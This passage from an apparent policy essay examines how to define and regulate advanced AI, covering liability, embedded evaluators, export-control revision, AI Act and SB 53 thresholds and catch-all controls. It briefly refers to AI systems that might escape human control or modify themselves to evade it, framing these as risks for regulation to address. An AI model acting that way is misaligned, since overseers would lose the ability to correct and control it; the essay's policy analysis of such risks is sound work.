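Courts apply the definition after an alleged harm, so they can examine what the system actually did, which is better evidence than any forecast. Aguirre expects some cases to involve developers who never claimed a safe harbour. He wants groups of companies, working with nonprofits and government agencies, to draw up standards for how courts should interpret liability in those cases. Placing the burden of proof on the developer is reasonable here too, since the victim would not have the logs or the model.

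Courts decide only after the harm, perhaps years later, and no company could pay for the worst disasters. Two courts might also reach different conclusions about the same model. Courts are a useful backstop for ordinary accidents, but systems that might escape human control need a decision in advance. The most practical arrangement is probably for developers to classify their own models, with any model above a threshold presumed to be in the strictest class unless shown otherwise. Only systems that remain in that class would need a licence.

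### What evaluators inside a company could show

An agency with few staff could rely partly on outside experts. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both announced that independent evaluators would work inside their companies. Such evaluators could supply several kinds of evidence that a regulator would struggle to get from outside:

- tests of early versions of a model, and of the finished version with its safeguards off
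- logs of what agents did during the company's own work, which show their actual autonomy
- the developer's best internal results, to compare with those it gave the regulator
- early notice that a new version or tool had made an old classification doubtful.

The last of these matters because findings go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend combining occasional deep assessments with reviews after major changes and automatic monitoring of whatever changes fastest. Someone who already works at the company can start such a review much sooner than an inspector who first has to negotiate access.

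Brundage and colleagues also describe four levels of assurance. At the first, which is the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company provides and mostly judge one system. At the second, they have more access to confidential information and examine the company as a whole. They can rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth was feasible when Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026. An embedded evaluator might reach the second level, which would not be enough for a regulator to treat its report as proof that the company had hidden nothing.

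Evaluators also could not establish what customers will do with a model after release, or prove that it lacks a trait because tests failed to find it. They work only at companies that let them in, and a developer with something to hide is unlikely to volunteer. If the company can choose its evaluators, end the arrangement or remove passages from reports, its cooperation may depend on favourable findings. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors. They would allow redactions in the published report but let regulators see the full text in some cases. A combination rule should require that regulators see the full text, because the removed passages may contain the findings that determine a model's class.

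### Changing a control list by consensus

Export controls show how slowly governments revise a shared definition. The Wassenaar Arrangement, whose lists cover conventional arms and dual-use goods, has 42 members and decides by consensus, so any member can block a proposal. Its members' main meeting normally takes place once a year, as NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement* explains. A proposal that misses one December meeting usually has to wait for the next.

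Russia is a member, and since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the members have agreed on few changes. The European Commission (2025) attributes this lack of agreement to Russia's behaviour. According to an analysis reported by WorldECR (2024), the other members cannot simply remove Russia, because it would have to vote for its own expulsion.

Small updates have continued. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) lists clearer entries for lasers, cameras, parachutes and seabed surveying equipment. The members also removed some temperature sensors and underwater lights that no longer had military significance. These changes are useful but unlikely to be controversial. The blocked proposals concerned more important technologies, including quantum computers and equipment for making advanced chips.

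Governments that supported those proposals began to adopt them separately. Safekipedia's *Wassenaar Arrangement* reports that the UK and Canada were among those applying their own controls by mid-2024. The EU took longer because it wanted one list for all 27 member states:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| January 2024 | The European Commission proposes a way to add blocked items to the EU list |
| May 2024 | EU ministers agree to work on it |
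| May 2025 | All member states tell the Commission that they have accepted the extra controls |
| November 2025 | The controls appear in the EU's official list |

EU law lets the Commission update the list to match commitments that member states have accepted as members of the international regimes, as Mondaq's *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List* explains. It does not require the whole regime to have agreed, so once all the member states had made the same commitment, the Commission could act even though the Wassenaar Arrangement had adopted nothing.

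By 2026 this had become routine. In September the Commission announced another update, which combined the regimes' 2025 decisions with further commitments from member states and, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026), added some advanced computing chips. EU countries can also list items alone, and others may then require licences for the same items. The compilation of national lists described in Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) makes this possible. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* observes that states increasingly act alone or in other groups, but that nobody has seriously tried to dismantle the old regimes.

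Matching national controls avoid the veto, but they cover only the countries that join, and exporters must check whether each government has used the same wording. They are not especially fast either. AEB's *Check your material master* says the latest EU update was published on November 19, 2026, almost a year after the Wassenaar meeting whose decisions it included. If METR's time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, the best AI agents could do tasks about nine times as long after such a delay (2^(11.5 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 9). An international agreement on AI should therefore set the traits and test methods, and leave the levels to a body that can act within weeks.

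### Who may amend an AI threshold

The EU's AI Act lets the Commission change the compute threshold, add benchmarks and update the criteria in Annex XIII by delegated act, a measure the Commission adopts alone under powers the legislature has given it. The Commission could probably use this power to set levels for autonomy, breadth and skill, but it could not require all three before the duties apply, because the Act itself joins its two main conditions with "or".

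The Commission has the power to change the threshold but had not committed to doing so by April 2026. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their companies, and that experts including Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. In February 2026 the Commission made reviewing the threshold a priority but postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). That postponed work seems more important than raising the threshold, which would reduce the number of models to supervise but also exempt more of the efficient models that led McCandlish to question compute thresholds.

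The same Commission has updated the dual-use list quite readily. It counts seven delegated acts between September 2021 and December 2025 to keep the list in line with international decisions and member states' commitments. Governments had already settled the substance of those updates, and the Commission mainly had to write it into EU law. With the AI threshold, it would have to choose the number itself and defend it against governments and companies. A fixed schedule might help, for instance by requiring the Commission to publish new test results every six months and either change the levels or explain why not.

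California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. Only the legislature can change them. This keeps an important choice with elected politicians, but they may take a long time to vote on a good recommendation.

The department must also prefer definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let developers know before training whether the law will cover them. All three criteria favour compute. A rule based on autonomy, breadth and skill would do badly on each, so the legislature would probably have to relax these instructions before the department could recommend such a rule. Bommasani and colleagues had advised the state to be ready to replace a measure as well as change its value, which is harder when the review criteria favour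 the existing measure.

A US federal agency can amend a definition only if Congress has given it that authority. For most rules, the agency must publish a proposal, take comments and respond to them. Companies can then challenge the final rule in court. Export controls are largely exempt from these steps, yet the Bureau of Industry and Security took 12 months to replace its first chip rule. An AI agency without that exemption would probably take longer.

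At least one bill introduced in Congress uses a combination of traits as its definition. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, defines "artificial superintelligence" as AI that works autonomously for long periods, matches or exceeds people at most mental tasks, and could change itself in ways that might evade human control. A system must have all of these traits or be easy to modify so that it has them. This definition is close to Aguirre's, but it adds self-modification and merges breadth and skill into one trait.

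But the bill uses training compute, rather than those traits, to decide which developers must submit their systems for government testing. Its threshold is 10^26 operations, the same as California's. The choice is understandable, since developers need to know whether they must enter the testing programme before it produces any results. It also means that a system trained with less compute could have every trait in the definition and never be tested by the government. Requiring developers to report surprising results from their own tests would reduce that gap.

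### Catch-all controls

No list of controlled goods stays complete, so most export control systems include a catch-all control like the one for missile parts. It usually applies when the government has warned the exporter about a sale, and also when the exporter knows, or has good reason to suspect, that the buyer wants unlisted goods for a forbidden purpose such as building chemical weapons. Even a pump with ordinary specifications can then need a licence.

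Catch-all controls let a government act before it has agreed on a new definition. They have become more important as the lists have fallen behind. Hamamoto's *Wassenaar Arrangement Under Strain* includes Japan's overhaul of its catch-all controls among the ways countries are getting around the deadlock.

Export rules based on how a chip will be used give exporters less certainty than rules based on its specifications. An exporter can compare a chip's specifications with a list in an afternoon, but finding out what a foreign customer will do with the chip may take weeks and still end in a guess. Large companies can pay specialists to investigate, while smaller ones may refuse legitimate customers to be safe, or sell without asking many questions. Two governments can also judge the same buyer differently.

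A catch-all based on use would work for some AI sales, such as a contract to install a model on a foreign military contractor's servers. It would work badly for a public service with millions of users, because the developer cannot investigate every user. It would work even less well for published parameters, because the developer may never learn who has downloaded them.

For AI, it would make more sense to base the catch-all on the system. The agency could use the power suggested earlier to add a named system to the rule immediately, provided it had evidence that the system was about as dangerous as those already covered. The Commission's power to designate models below its compute threshold works much like this.

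Such a power needs limits, or developers will see little point in meeting the written definition. The law could require the agency to give the developer its reasons, and the order could expire after six months unless the agency confirmed it with new tests. The agency should also publish enough information for other companies to judge their own models. The AI Act already requires the Commission to keep a public list of systemic-risk models, subject to the protection of trade secrets.
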